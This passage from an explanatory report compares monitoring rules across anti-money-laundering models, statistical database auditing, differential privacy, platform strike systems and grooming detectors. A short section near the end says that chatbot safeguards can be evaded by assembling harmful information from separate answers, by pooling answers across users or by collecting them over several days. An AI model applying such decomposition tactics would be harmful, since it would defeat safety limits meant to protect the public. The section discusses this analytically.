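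They then trained machine learning models on the first nine months and tested them on the last three. Such a model learns from labeled examples which histories resemble past laundering and gives each account a risk score, so an analyst doesn't need to write down a threshold as they would for a scenario. To test how well the models handled unfamiliar methods, the researchers left three of the ten types out of the training labels.

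The models for the banks used everything a bank would know about its own customers. The operator's model used only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and codes in place of the sender's and receiver's names. In a third arrangement, each bank's model also received the operator's risk scores and learned when to rely on them. Every model flagged the riskiest 1 percent of accounts, so a model that found more launderers also raised fewer false alerts. The BIS Innovation Hub reported these shares of illicit accounts found:

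| Type of scheme | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks with the operator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training labels | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Left out of the training labels | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Together, the banks and the operator found 12 percent more illicit accounts than the banks did alone, and 26 percent more for the unfamiliar types. The benefit was greatest for schemes that spread money over many accounts at different banks. It was much smaller for schemes that used few accounts or mixed electronic payments with cash, because the operator has no record of the cash.

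The experiment also measured how the share of false alerts changed as the operator's model flagged more accounts. When it flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5 percent of the alerts were false and about 475 were correct. At the other end of the range, with 10,000 accounts flagged, it found 51 percent of the illicit accounts, but 73 percent of the alerts were false. About 2,700 were correct, which is less than six times as many as before, from 20 times as many alerts.

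Models that searched for unusual behavior without labeled examples found 6 percent of illicit accounts, compared with 39 percent for the operator's trained model, and 92 to 95 percent of their alerts were false. Unusual behavior alone is a poor sign of crime because most of it is lawful.

The method would probably perform worse at a real bank than it did in these tests. The researchers knew which simulated accounts were illicit, while a real bank can learn only from its past investigations, and most laundering is never detected. They also based the simulated schemes on published reports and expert advice, so experts already knew even the types left out of training, while real launderers may use methods that no expert has described. The simulation also had no business accounts, which both Sze's network and the one with $122 million in cash used at TD. The BIS Innovation Hub itself called the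 improvement material but small.

One objection is that the system would analyze everybody's payments to find a few criminals. The BIS Innovation Hub replies that the operator already stores the data, and that its model needs neither names nor other personal details. The operator therefore wouldn't have to collect more information about customers, but other concerns remain. Codes would replace customers' names in the analysis, but a customer's bank would have to know whom a risk score refers to in order to investigate. Banks would also have to tell the operator how their investigations ended so that the model could keep learning, which would give the operator a list of suspected accounts, though without names. The report states that a working system would need the consent of banks and ultimately of their customers, and leaves the legal questions for later work.

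### FinCEN's proposal to judge effectiveness

Since no monitor finds all laundering, a regulator has to decide how much a bank may miss. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed to define when a bank's anti-money laundering program counts as "effective", and accepted that no institution can realistically detect and report every transaction that might be illicit. *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Subject to Inquiry, notes that supervisors have long taken this position in practice.

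Under the proposal, a program is effective if the bank has done two things:

- **Established it.** The bank must assess its risks, design controls to match them, arrange independent tests, train its staff and put a person in the United States in charge. It must direct more attention to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones.
- **Maintained it.** The bank must carry out the program "in all material respects".

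The distinction would affect penalties. If a bank has properly established its program, regulators could take major action over how it runs the program only for a "significant or systemic" failure. They would also have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice before taking major supervisory action under the authority it delegates to them. A bank with a poorly designed program would not get this protection.

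Despite its name, this standard can't measure how much of the laundering a bank catches, because nobody knows how much there is to catch. A bank that files few reports may have honest customers or a monitor that misses nearly everything, and the number of reports doesn't show which. So examiners still have to judge how the bank's program is designed and carried out, even though Treasury Secretary Bessent has criticized supervisors for a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) likewise concludes that the essential structure of the programs would stay the same.

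The main risk is that a bank could use the new flexibility to save money and describe the transactions it ignores as low risk. FinCEN tries to prevent this by having examiners check whether the bank's spending matches its own risk assessment. Two of its examples of failure closely fit TD Bank: a monitoring system that misses material volumes or types of transactions, and a bank that starts offering a new product without adjusting its controls to the risks, as TD did with Zelle. But FinCEN sets no figure for "material" or "systemic". Leaving out 92 percent of transactions would surely qualify, while a bank that left out 10 percent could argue that its choice was reasonable.

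The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other bank regulators' April proposal, published a matching one in July. If FinCEN adopts its version unchanged, banks will have 12 months before it takes effect, according to K2 Integrity (2026), a consulting firm.

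## Limits on repeated queries to a statistical database

For some databases, mathematicians can define exactly when a history of queries is harmful, whereas nobody can count the money laundering that a bank's scenarios miss. A *statistical database* holds records about individuals but answers only questions about groups. A hospital might let researchers ask how many patients have diabetes, but not whether a particular patient has it. Each event in the history is a query with its answer, and the rule is that the answers together must not reveal any one person's value.

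Two harmless sums can break this rule. Suppose a company lets managers ask for the total salary of any group of at least ten employees. One manager asks for two totals:

- Everyone in the sales department (20 people): $1,460,000
- Everyone in the sales department who joined before June (19 people): $1,380,000

The manager knows who joined after that, and so learns that this person earns $80,000. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call this a differencing attack. Raising the minimum group size doesn't prevent it, because the subtraction works just as well with a million people.

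An attack can also use groups that look unrelated. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, describe a database of nine contributors to political parties. It gives only the total for everyone who shares an attribute, such as an industry, a region, a political leaning or the level of favoritism the administration showed them. There are 12 such totals, and each covers three people. No group consists of another group plus one person, so a search for differencing attacks would find nothing. But the totals still reveal what the first contributor, C1, gave:

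```
9 × C1 = steel + 2 × high favoritism + 3 × West + 6 × Northeast
         − 4 × sugar − 2 × Republicans − independents − 2 × medium favoritism
```

The other eight contributors cancel out. The right side comes to $540,000, so C1 gave $60,000.

### Limits on size and overlap

Dobkin and colleagues asked how many queries an attacker needs if the database restricts which groups they can ask about. Suppose every query must cover exactly k people, no two queries may have more than r people in common, and the attacker already knows l of the values. The attacker then needs at least

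1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r

queries to learn another value. If k is 100, r is 10 and the attacker knows nothing in advance, this comes to 10.9, so the database can safely answer ten queries. If the attacker already knows 50 of the values, it can safely answer only five.

The proof uses the fact that to isolate one person's value, the attacker has to cancel everyone else's, and a value can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. The first query includes 100 people. Each later query can repeat at most ten of them, so the attacker needs about ten more queries to repeat the other 99.

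These limits are simple to apply, but they block a lot of legitimate research. A researcher who has asked about 100 nurses can't then ask about 100 night-shift workers if more than ten people are in both groups. And ten queries is very few for a database that many people want to use.

### Query auditing

A *query auditor* refuses a query only if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal someone's value. When the queries ask for sums of numbers that can take any value, the auditor can treat each answer as an equation and use linear algebra to check whether the equations determine any one person's value. The summary state is manageable because a sum that can be computed from earlier sums adds no information. With 1,000 people, the auditor never needs to store more than 1,000 equations, however many queries it answers.

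Audit Expert, a system proposed in 1982, audits sum queries. According to *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise*, people considered it suitable only for small databases when it had to check queries as they arrived. It was much more efficient in a static mode.

Auditing is harder when the values are yes or no, such as whether a patient has a disease. In an example from Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, a user has learned three sums about four people:

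- x + y + w = 1
- y + z = 1
- x + z = 1

If the values could be any numbers, there would be many solutions, such as x = y = 0.3, w = 0.4 and z = 0.7. An auditor that uses only linear algebra would therefore allow all three queries. But if each value must be 0 or 1, there is only one solution. The last two equations make x and y equal, and they can't both be 1 because the first sum would then be too large. So x and y are 0, w and z are 1, and the three answers together reveal everyone's value.

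Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) report in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* that Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that checking for such disclosures is coNP-complete. Every known method for problems of this kind can take time that grows exponentially with the number of people. Dwork and Roth note that if users can write queries in a rich enough language, there may be no algorithm that decides whether two queries form a differencing attack.

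Kleinberg and colleagues also found a condition under which sums of yes-or-no values are safe. Suppose for every person in the database, someone else has the opposite value and appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two people's values would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't reveal either value. An auditor can refuse any query that would break this condition, but it will also refuse some harmless ones.

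The rule may also be too weak, because an auditor that checks only whether a user can deduce an exact value would let the user narrow a salary down to either $80,000 or $81,000. Jonsson and Krokhin studied a stricter rule, under which answers disclose a value if they leave at most K possibilities. For some types of query, an efficient method can check whether at most K possibilities remain, but checking whether at most K + 1 remain is coNP-complete.

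### When a refusal reveals a value

Non-disclosure is a safety property, because a user can't unlearn a value. The database can withhold any answer, but this may not prevent disclosure, because the user also learns something from a refusal.

Suppose a database holds three numbers, a, b and c. A user asks for the largest of the three, and the answer is 9. The user then asks for the larger of a and b. The auditor looks up the true answer and decides whether giving it would reveal a value:

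| Larger of a and b | What the answer would reveal | Auditor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a or b is 9, but the user can't tell which | Answer |
| Less than 9 | c must be 9 | Refuse |

The auditor refuses only if c is 9 and the other two numbers are smaller. So a user who knows how the auditor works can infer from the refusal that c is 9, which is what the refusal was meant to hide.

Shmatikov's slides include an example by Kobbi Nissim in which one refusal reveals three values. A user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest. The largest is at least 5, and it is 5 only if all three are equal. Any larger answer would fit many combinations, so the auditor refuses only if all three numbers are 5.

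The auditor's refusals leak information because they depend on the confidential data. Refusals under the Chinese Wall rule don't have this problem, because they depend only on facts the consultant can know.

### Simulatable auditing

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a way to keep refusals from revealing information. A *simulatable* auditor decides whether to refuse a query using only that query and the earlier queries and answers. The user has all of this information and could work out the decision in advance, so they learn nothing new from a refusal.

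In the example with a, b and c, a simulatable auditor can use only the fact that the largest number is 9. The larger of a and b might be less than 9, in which case answering the second query would reveal that c is 9. The auditor must therefore refuse that query whatever the numbers are. If the three numbers come independently from the same continuous distribution, c is the largest only a third of the time, so two thirds of the time the auditor withholds an answer, 9, that would have revealed nobody's value.

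The number of extra queries that simulatable auditing refuses depends on the type of data. For sums of numbers that can take any value, it refuses no extra queries, because the auditor can tell whether a set of sums determines a value from which people each sum covers, without looking at the data. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes an auditor that prevents refusals from leaking information when users mix sums, maximums, minimums and other types of query.

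For yes-or-no data, a simulatable auditor has to refuse every query. Suppose a user's first query asks how many people in a group of 50 have a disease. The answer could be 50, which would reveal that every one of them has it. The auditor can't check whether the answer is 50, so it has to refuse. The same argument applies to every other group. To be useful, the database must either accept a small risk of disclosure or stop giving exact answers.

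### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* takes the second option. The database adds random noise to its answers so that no answer depends much on any one person's record. Formally, let x and y be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be the procedure that produces answers. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S]

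The number ε (epsilon) limits the *privacy loss*. If ε is 0.1, including someone's record can make any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely. If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.72 times.

Dwork and Roth illustrate the idea with a survey method for sensitive questions, such as whether someone has broken the law. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands on tails. If it lands on heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who broke the law says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who didn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. No single answer shows for certain whether that person broke the law, but researchers can still estimate how many participants did. If 40 percent say "yes", about 30 percent have broken the law.

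Now suppose the researchers ask the same people again, with new coin flips. Someone who broke the law says "yes" both times with probability 9/16, compared with 1/16 for someone who didn't. The ratio is now 9, and ε is 2.2. After ten rounds the ratio could reach 59,049, with an ε of about 11. The probabilities multiply, so the losses add up. This is the basic *composition* rule:

total loss ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

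The rule still applies if the queries are all different. The database can therefore set a total *privacy budget* and deduct each answer's ε from it. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, describe a trusted server that adds noise to each true answer before returning it. One person can change a count by at most 1, and a standard method adds noise that averages 1/ε in size. With a total budget of 1, divided equally, the trade-off is:

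| Counts answered | ε for each | Average error in each count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 person |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 people |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 people |

An error of ten people hardly matters in a count of 50,000 patients, but it makes a count of 12 useless. It also defeats the differencing attack, because when two counts are each off by ten people on average, subtracting one from the other doesn't reveal whether one more patient has diabetes.

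The budget is much simpler to monitor than a query auditor's history. The summary state is one number, the amount used so far, so the database doesn't need to store past queries or answers. If the database sets each ε without using the data, its refusals also reveal nothing about anyone, because they depend only on how much of the budget is left.

The basic rule adds up the losses to give a worst-case limit. A more advanced rule gives a lower limit for a long series of queries, but with a tiny probability that the actual loss exceeds it. Dwork and Roth give the example of a man whose data is in 10,000 databases over his lifetime. To keep his total loss within 1, the basic rule would allow each database an ε of 1/10,000. The advanced rule allows about 1/801, or 12 times as much, with a probability of e⁻³² (about one in 79 trillion) that his total loss exceeds 1.

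Differential privacy also changes what counts as a disclosure. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise the premiums of everyone it knows to smoke. Although a smoker in the study may then pay more, Dwork and Roth don't count this as a loss of privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that person's data.

### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau must publish detailed population counts, which states use to draw voting districts, while keeping individual answers confidential. In the two censuses before it adopted differential privacy, it relied mainly on data swapping, which exchanges some households' records between places. Campaign Legal Center (2021), an advocacy group, explains that the Bureau changed methods because swapping had failed to protect against new threats.

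The Bureau's committee raised the privacy budget several times before the final release. A 2018 test used an ε of only 0.25, according to the Census Bureau (2019). The later budgets come from the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) and the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*:

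| Data | ε for people | ε for housing units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four demonstration sets | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 demonstration | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final redistricting data | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The Bureau used most of the last increase to make its counts of total population and of race by ethnicity more accurate for block groups and larger areas.

Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy on the redistricting data, claiming the added noise would make the numbers inaccurate. Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, had raised concerns about the accuracy of earlier versions, but he criticized the final budget for offering too little privacy. "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless," he said, according to the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool*.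 Ron Jarmin, the Bureau's acting director, said the settings struck the best balance between detailed statistics and the legal duty to protect people's data.

Ruggles's objection to the final budget is reasonable. An ε of 19.61 allows one person's data to make an outcome up to about 330 million times as likely. The real privacy loss may be far smaller, but such a high limit gives people little assurance. But the Bureau couldn't simply return to an ε of 0.25, because it had warned that the data from that test might not be accurate enough for any other use. The Bureau can calculate how accurate the data will be under each budget, but it can't use mathematics alone to decide how much privacy to give up for better voting districts.

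The redistricting data was also only one of the Census Bureau's releases. The Bureau later chose separate privacy settings for its Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, planned for May 2023. That file repeats six tables from the redistricting data unchanged, which adds no privacy loss because they contain nothing new, but any new noisy tables add to the total loss.

### Who shares the budget

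Both auditing and privacy budgets can fail if the database keeps a separate history for each user. One manager could ask for the sales department's total salary, and a colleague could ask for the total without the newest employee. Neither learns anything about that employee alone, but together they can work out the salary. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) lists such collusion as one of the main problems with refusing queries, along with the work of keeping track of earlier queries. With differential privacy, if each account has a budget of 1, then 50 researchers who pool their answers, or one person with 50 accounts, can bring the total privacy loss to 50.

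A single budget shared by everyone prevents this, but the first few researchers could use it all. Dwork and Roth consider a fixed ε for each query too weak and the same ε for the database's whole lifetime too strict. They suggest a budget for each study or each researcher as a compromise, but point out that someone would then have to define "study" and "researcher".

Even a shared budget covers only one database. If Bob's data is in 10,000 databases, the ideal monitor would add up his privacy losses across all of them, but the administrators of those databases may not know that the others exist.

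When the privacy budget runs out, the database has to stop answering new queries. It can't reset the budget each month, as a bank resets its cash totals each day, because users keep the old answers. They could ask the same question every month and average the answers until the noise disappeared. Dwork and Roth suggest a public registry that would show how fast each organization uses up its privacy budget and set a cap, after which the organization must retire the data. Organizations that caused very large privacy losses would pay a financial penalty.

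The Census Bureau spends the privacy budget on a fixed set of tables and publishes them, so the budget can't run out in the middle of someone's research. Anyone can then analyze the tables as often as they like, alone or with others, without further loss of privacy. But the Bureau has to decide in advance which questions deserve accurate answers. Dwork and Roth stress that no method can give unlimited accurate answers, because "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy".

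### What carries over to free text

Researchers have found that people can also assemble harmful information from separate AI answers that each seem acceptable. Some lessons from databases apply directly. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a secret only when the user guesses it correctly, the refusal confirms the guess. Users can get around a per-user limit by combining their answers, and around a daily limit by collecting answers over several days.

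But these calculations don't apply to conversations. A database has a fixed list of values to protect, so an auditor can define disclosure as the point where only one solution remains. There is no agreed list of the chemistry facts that would make a user dangerous, and the user may already know some of them or find the rest in a library.

An ε of 0.1 represents the same privacy loss bound for every query, and the values can be added across queries. The risk from a chatbot's answers has no such unit. Two paragraphs of technical advice might be worthless separately but complete a dangerous procedure together, while a hundred others might only repeat what the user already knew. Adding noise doesn't solve this either. A count that is off by ten can still be useful to a researcher, but a chatbot that randomly changed the doses in its medical advice could kill someone.

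## Platform rules on repeated violations and on grooming

Online platforms keep a running total of each user's content violations, much as a privacy budget adds up small losses until the database has to stop answering. Each violation adds a *strike* to the account, and more strikes bring heavier penalties. This rule is easy to compute because a moderator or a program has already judged each post on its own. Grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child online in order to abuse them, is much harder to detect because every message in the conversation may look innocent.

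### Strikes on YouTube and Facebook

YouTube usually answers a channel's first violation with a warning, which expires only if the owner takes a short training course. It gives strikes for later violations, and each strike expires after 90 days. The first strike blocks the channel from uploading for a week, and a second within the same 90 days blocks it for two weeks. After a third within 90 days, YouTube may remove the channel permanently.

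Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps strikes for a year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*. For most violations on Facebook, Meta's *Restricting accounts* gives these penalties:

| Strikes | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No posting for 1 day |
| 8 | No posting for 3 days |
| 9 | No posting for 7 days |
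| 10 or more | No posting for 30 days |

Suppose someone breaks a minor rule every few weeks on both platforms and never takes YouTube's course. Each platform removes the post on the same day. The table counts the strikes in force after each violation:

| Violation | YouTube strikes | YouTube penalty | Facebook strikes | Facebook penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 10 | 0 | Warning | 1 | Warning |
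| February 1 | 1 | 1 week | 2 | Some features |
| March 15 | 2 | 2 weeks | 3 | Some features |
| May 10 | 2 | 2 weeks | 4 | Some features |
| July 1 | 2 | 2 weeks | 5 | Some features |
| August 20 | 2 | 2 weeks | 6 | Some features |
| October 10 | 2 | 2 weeks | 7 | 1 day |
| December 1 | 2 | 2 weeks | 8 | 3 days |
| January 20 | 2 | 2 weeks | 8 | 3 days |

On YouTube, the February strike expired on May 2. If the May violation had come on May 1, the channel would have had three strikes and YouTube could have removed it. On Facebook, the number of strikes rises until the following January, when the oldest expires as a new one arrives. At this pace the user never reaches the third strike on YouTube or the ninth on Facebook. Both companies also reserve the right to close the accounts of persistent violators, so the user could still lose either account.

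Suppose another user uploads four forbidden videos, on March 1, 2, 10 and 25. YouTube can remove the channel on March 25, while Facebook would only have limited some features. YouTube's short window catches bursts of violations, whereas Facebook's is long enough to catch a slow series. Both monitors need little memory because their summary state is a short list of dates.

### Expiry and severity

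If strikes never expired, anyone who posts a lot would eventually collect enough of them for a ban, even without breaking a rule. Suppose moderators wrongly remove one post in 10,000. Someone who posts 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, would get an average of 0.73 undeserved strikes a year. Without expiry, these would add up to seven strikes in just under ten years on average. With Meta's one-year limit, this person would have 0.73 active strikes on average.

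Counting all violations equally would also treat a death threat like a photograph that shows too much skin. Meta therefore disables an account after a single post if the violation is severe enough, such as child sexual exploitation. YouTube can likewise close a channel after one case of severe abuse. Meta also gives no strike for most violating posts that are more than 90 days old, but the limit is four years for more severe violations.

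The count also depends on when the platform acts. If Meta removes several posts at once, without having notified the user about each, it may count them as one strike. Five forbidden posts could lead to five strikes if moderators find them one by one, but only one if they find them together. This makes sense if the purpose of a strike is to give the user a chance to change, but two users with identical posts can then get different penalties.

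Before 2023, Facebook moved quickly to long penalties, such as a 30-day block. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, kept pressing the company to make its penalties more proportionate. In response, Bickert announced in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) that account restrictions would typically begin at the seventh violation. She admitted that Meta sometimes misses the context, as when someone jokes "I'm on my way to kidnap you" before taking a friend to dinner.

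Meta found that nearly 80 percent of users with few strikes didn't break its rules again in the next 60 days. In 2019, YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* reported that 94 percent of those who got a first strike never got a second. Neither company compared these users with violators who received no warning, so the figures don't prove that warnings work. They do suggest that a low threshold would mostly punish people who weren't going to continue.

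According to Bickert, the long blocks also made persistent violators harder to identify and sometimes let them stay on the site longer. A blocked account cannot post, so it takes longer to collect the strikes needed for removal.

### When the count is too slow

Strikes can accumulate too slowly to stop a dangerous user. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. But on Instagram these restrictions only prevent live broadcasts, so the user kept posting. Two of his posts showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it.

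Meta didn't review those posts until the journalist complained to employees she knew. The account was then close to, but still below, the number of strikes that leads to removal. Meta disabled it under a separate rule on egregious violations, and the Board agreed with that decision. Better weights wouldn't have helped earlier, because an unreviewed post adds nothing to the count, whatever its severity.

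The Board also criticized the rules themselves. One Meta page set the 30-day block at five strikes, and another set it at ten. Meta hadn't published the full list of penalties on Instagram, and for egregious violations it had no option between permanent removal and the ordinary strike system. The Board wants platforms to publish all their thresholds, including the one for permanent removal.

When a platform publishes its thresholds, users know how many violations they can commit without reaching them, just as bank customers who know the $10,000 threshold can avoid cash reports. Publishing does less harm here, though, because a platform still removes each forbidden post it finds, even from a user with few strikes.

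### Article 23 of the Digital Services Act

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act (European Parliament and Council, 2022) requires platforms to warn users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content" and then suspend them for a reasonable period (quoted in Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Platforms must also stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

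The article doesn't define "frequently". Platforms must decide case by case and consider at least four factors:

- the number of manifestly illegal items the user posted in a given period
- their share of everything the user posted in that period
- the gravity of the misuse, including the kind of illegal content and its consequences
- the user's intention, if the platform can identify it

The number and the share can point in opposite directions. Compare a large marketplace seller with a small new account over one month:

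| | Seller | New account |
|---|---|---|
| Items posted | 5,000 | 10 |
| Manifestly illegal items | 20 | 5 |
| Share | 0.4% | 50% |

A platform would suspend only the seller if its threshold were ten illegal items, and only the new account if its threshold were a 10 percent share of illegal items. If it required users to meet both thresholds, it would suspend neither, and if either were enough, it would suspend both. The seller exposes the public to four times as much illegal content, but the new account seems to exist largely to post it. The gravity of the violations could decide which user to suspend, for example if the seller's 20 items are counterfeit handbags and the new account's five posts call for violence.

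A rule based only on the share is easy to evade. If the owner of the new account adds 490 harmless posts, the share drops from 50 percent to 1 percent, with all five illegal posts still there. The share is also unreliable for users with few posts, since a user whose only post is illegal has a share of 100 percent. A rule based only on the number of illegal posts doesn't have these weaknesses, but it is stricter on people who post a lot, and a user can get around it by spreading the posts over several accounts. YouTube forbids users to get around a restriction with another channel, but to enforce this it has to find out who owns the other channel.

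To compute the share of a user's posts that are illegal, the monitor must count the lawful posts too. YouTube's and Facebook's published penalties depend on the number and severity of a user's strikes, not on how much the user posts. Article 23 doesn't require the two companies to add this share to their strike systems, because many strikes are for lawful content that breaks only the platform's own rules.

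A user's intention is as hard to observe here as in structuring, but it is only one of four factors under Article 23. A platform that can't identify it can still base its decision on the other three.

### The PAN-2012 competition

Article 23 and the strike systems depend on posts that each break a rule. A grooming conversation may go on for a long time without a message that does. An adult who asks a child about school and hobbies may be a relative, a coach or an abuser, and only the way the conversation develops may show which. Researchers have therefore trained programs on past conversations instead of trying to write the rule as a formula.

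Much of this work began with PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012*, a competition in which teams searched chat logs for predators and for the lines that best showed their behavior. According to one entrant's paper, *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile*, the training data had 66,914 conversations among 97,671 users, of whom only 142 were predators.

PAN judged the entries by *precision*, the share of flagged users who were predators, and *recall*, the share of predators who were flagged. The main ranking combined the two but gave precision more weight, so that false accusations lowered a team's score more than missed predators did. The best team scored 0.93 out of 1.

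Scores for individual lines were much worse. The best was 0.48, and the team that won the main task scored 0.0002. One reason is that the organizers hadn't told the teams which kinds of messages to count as grooming. A program could identify the predator from the whole conversation, but people had no agreed way to decide which lines made it grooming.

The competition tested whether programs could analyze finished conversations, which helps prosecutors more than it helps the child. The organizers also split the chats wherever the participants paused for more than 25 minutes, so a program couldn't follow a conversation over several weeks.

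### Scores that penalize delay

Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, turned the task into a monitoring problem. The program reads a chat from the beginning and decides after each message whether to warn. A warning is final, but until it gives one, the program keeps reading and never declares an ongoing chat safe. Its verdict is therefore either "violated" or "undecided". If it could clear a chat early, an abuser could get past it by starting with a long run of harmless messages.

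Precision and recall alone would reward a program that waits until it is certain, by which time the child may have been harmed. Vogt and colleagues therefore use a score that falls as the warning comes later. For a warning after message l, the penalty is

penalty(l) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(l − 1)))

It is 0 for a warning after the first message and approaches 1 as l grows. The number p determines how fast it rises. The other two formulas are

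speed = 1 − (median penalty over the grooming chats that the program found)

score = F1 × speed

where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

To choose p, they looked at chats in which earlier researchers had labeled the messages. At the median, about 20 grooming messages had appeared by message 90, so they set the penalty to 0.5 there, which gives p = ln(3)/89, or about 0.0123. The usual method would have set the penalty to 0.5 at the median chat length, 1,055 messages, which they considered far too late.

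Suppose a test includes four grooming chats. A program detects three, after 18, 90 and 200 messages. It misses the fourth and wrongly flags one normal chat.

1. Precision and recall are both 3/4, so F1 is 0.75.
2. The penalties for the three warnings are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.84.
3. The median penalty is 0.50, so the speed is also 0.50.
4. The score is 0.75 × 0.50, or about 0.38.

The score uses the median, so it ignores how late the slowest warning is. It would still be 0.38 if the slowest warning had come after 2,000 messages instead of 200, but it would have been 0.51 if the second warning had come after 54 messages instead of 90. The score also measures delay in messages rather than harm, and a warning after message 90 may be early in one chat and too late in another. Vogt and colleagues suggest that future work set p separately for each chat.

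Their program first uses a language model called BERT to classify whether the latest 50 messages look like grooming. It then warns if enough of the last ten results were positive, so that one suspicious passage doesn't trigger a warning by itself. The summary state contains only the last 50 messages and ten yes-or-no results, so the program has no record of anything the participants wrote much earlier, even in a chat that has gone on for months.

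They tested three versions of BERT, including one designed for phones. The figures for accuracy and speed are averages over three training runs:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Median messages before warning | Speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.88 | 0.89 | 54 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| BERT-base | 0.82 | 0.96 | 18 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| MobileBERT | 0.69 | 0.95 | 44 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The highest score, 0.81, combines results from two different tests. The researchers measured speed on complete grooming chats, but they had no complete normal chats, so they measured accuracy on short pieces of conversation. In the grooming chats, adult volunteers posed as children, and studies suggest that such chats lack the threats and pressure found in real ones. The data came from 2012 or earlier and contained no emoji. Vogt and colleagues state that their models aren't ready for real use.

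### Warnings for the wrong reason

A later study, *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025), tested the same kind of program more strictly. It used 69 complete grooming chats, with labels for each message, and 11,733 normal chats. It counted a warning as correct only if it came at a message from the phases in which the adult introduces sexual topics or tries to arrange contact. The study also trained a new program, SCoRL, with rewards for warning early at such a message and penalties for warning at any other.

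| | BERT-base | SCoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming chats with a warning | 100% | 98.6% |
| Warnings that concern a grooming chat | 21.5% | 54.8% |
| Warnings that also come at a risky message | 4.7% | 47.5% |
| Speed | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Score under the stricter test | 0.06 | 0.37 |

These percentages imply that BERT-base gave about 320 warnings. About 250 were in normal chats, and only about 15 came at a risky message in a grooming chat. The other 54 or so came in grooming chats, at messages that could have appeared in any conversation.

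BERT-base's precision fell from 0.82 in the original test to 0.215 in the new one, mainly because grooming was much rarer in the new test. The same effect makes most bank alerts false. BERT-base's false alarm rate was between 2 and 3 percent in both tests.

It is debatable whether a warning at a harmless message in a grooming chat is a mistake, since it gives the child the early protection they need. An and colleagues count it as an error because the program had no good reason to warn and would do the same in an innocent chat. Vogt and colleagues had deliberately avoided judging individual messages because they considered it highly subjective which one starts the grooming. The choice also affects how programs rank. Under the older measure, which accepts a warning anywhere in a grooming chat, a simpler program trained on the same labels scored 0.49 and SCoRL only 0.40.

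The 250 warnings in normal chats are errors under either measure, and real use would probably produce more. Normal chats in the test averaged 36 messages, while grooming chats averaged about 2,050. A monitor that never clears a chat can make a mistake at every message. If each stretch of 36 messages had an independent 2 percent chance of a false warning, a 2,000-message chat between friends would have a 67 percent chance of at least one. At SCoRL's rate of about 0.5 percent, the chance would still be 24 percent. Mistakes within one chat aren't independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a test should include long normal conversations.

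The shortage of labeled data may become less of an obstacle because large language models don't need large sets of hand-labeled examples. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) found that a large language model that uses the surrounding conversation detected harassment better than two older classifiers, but the study did not test it on grooming.

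### Reading private conversations

Strike systems can work largely with public posts, but a grooming monitor has to process private messages. It has to process everyone's, because nobody knows in advance which chats are dangerous. Critics object that this is mass surveillance. Mistakes can also have severe consequences, since a warning may lead police to investigate an innocent person.

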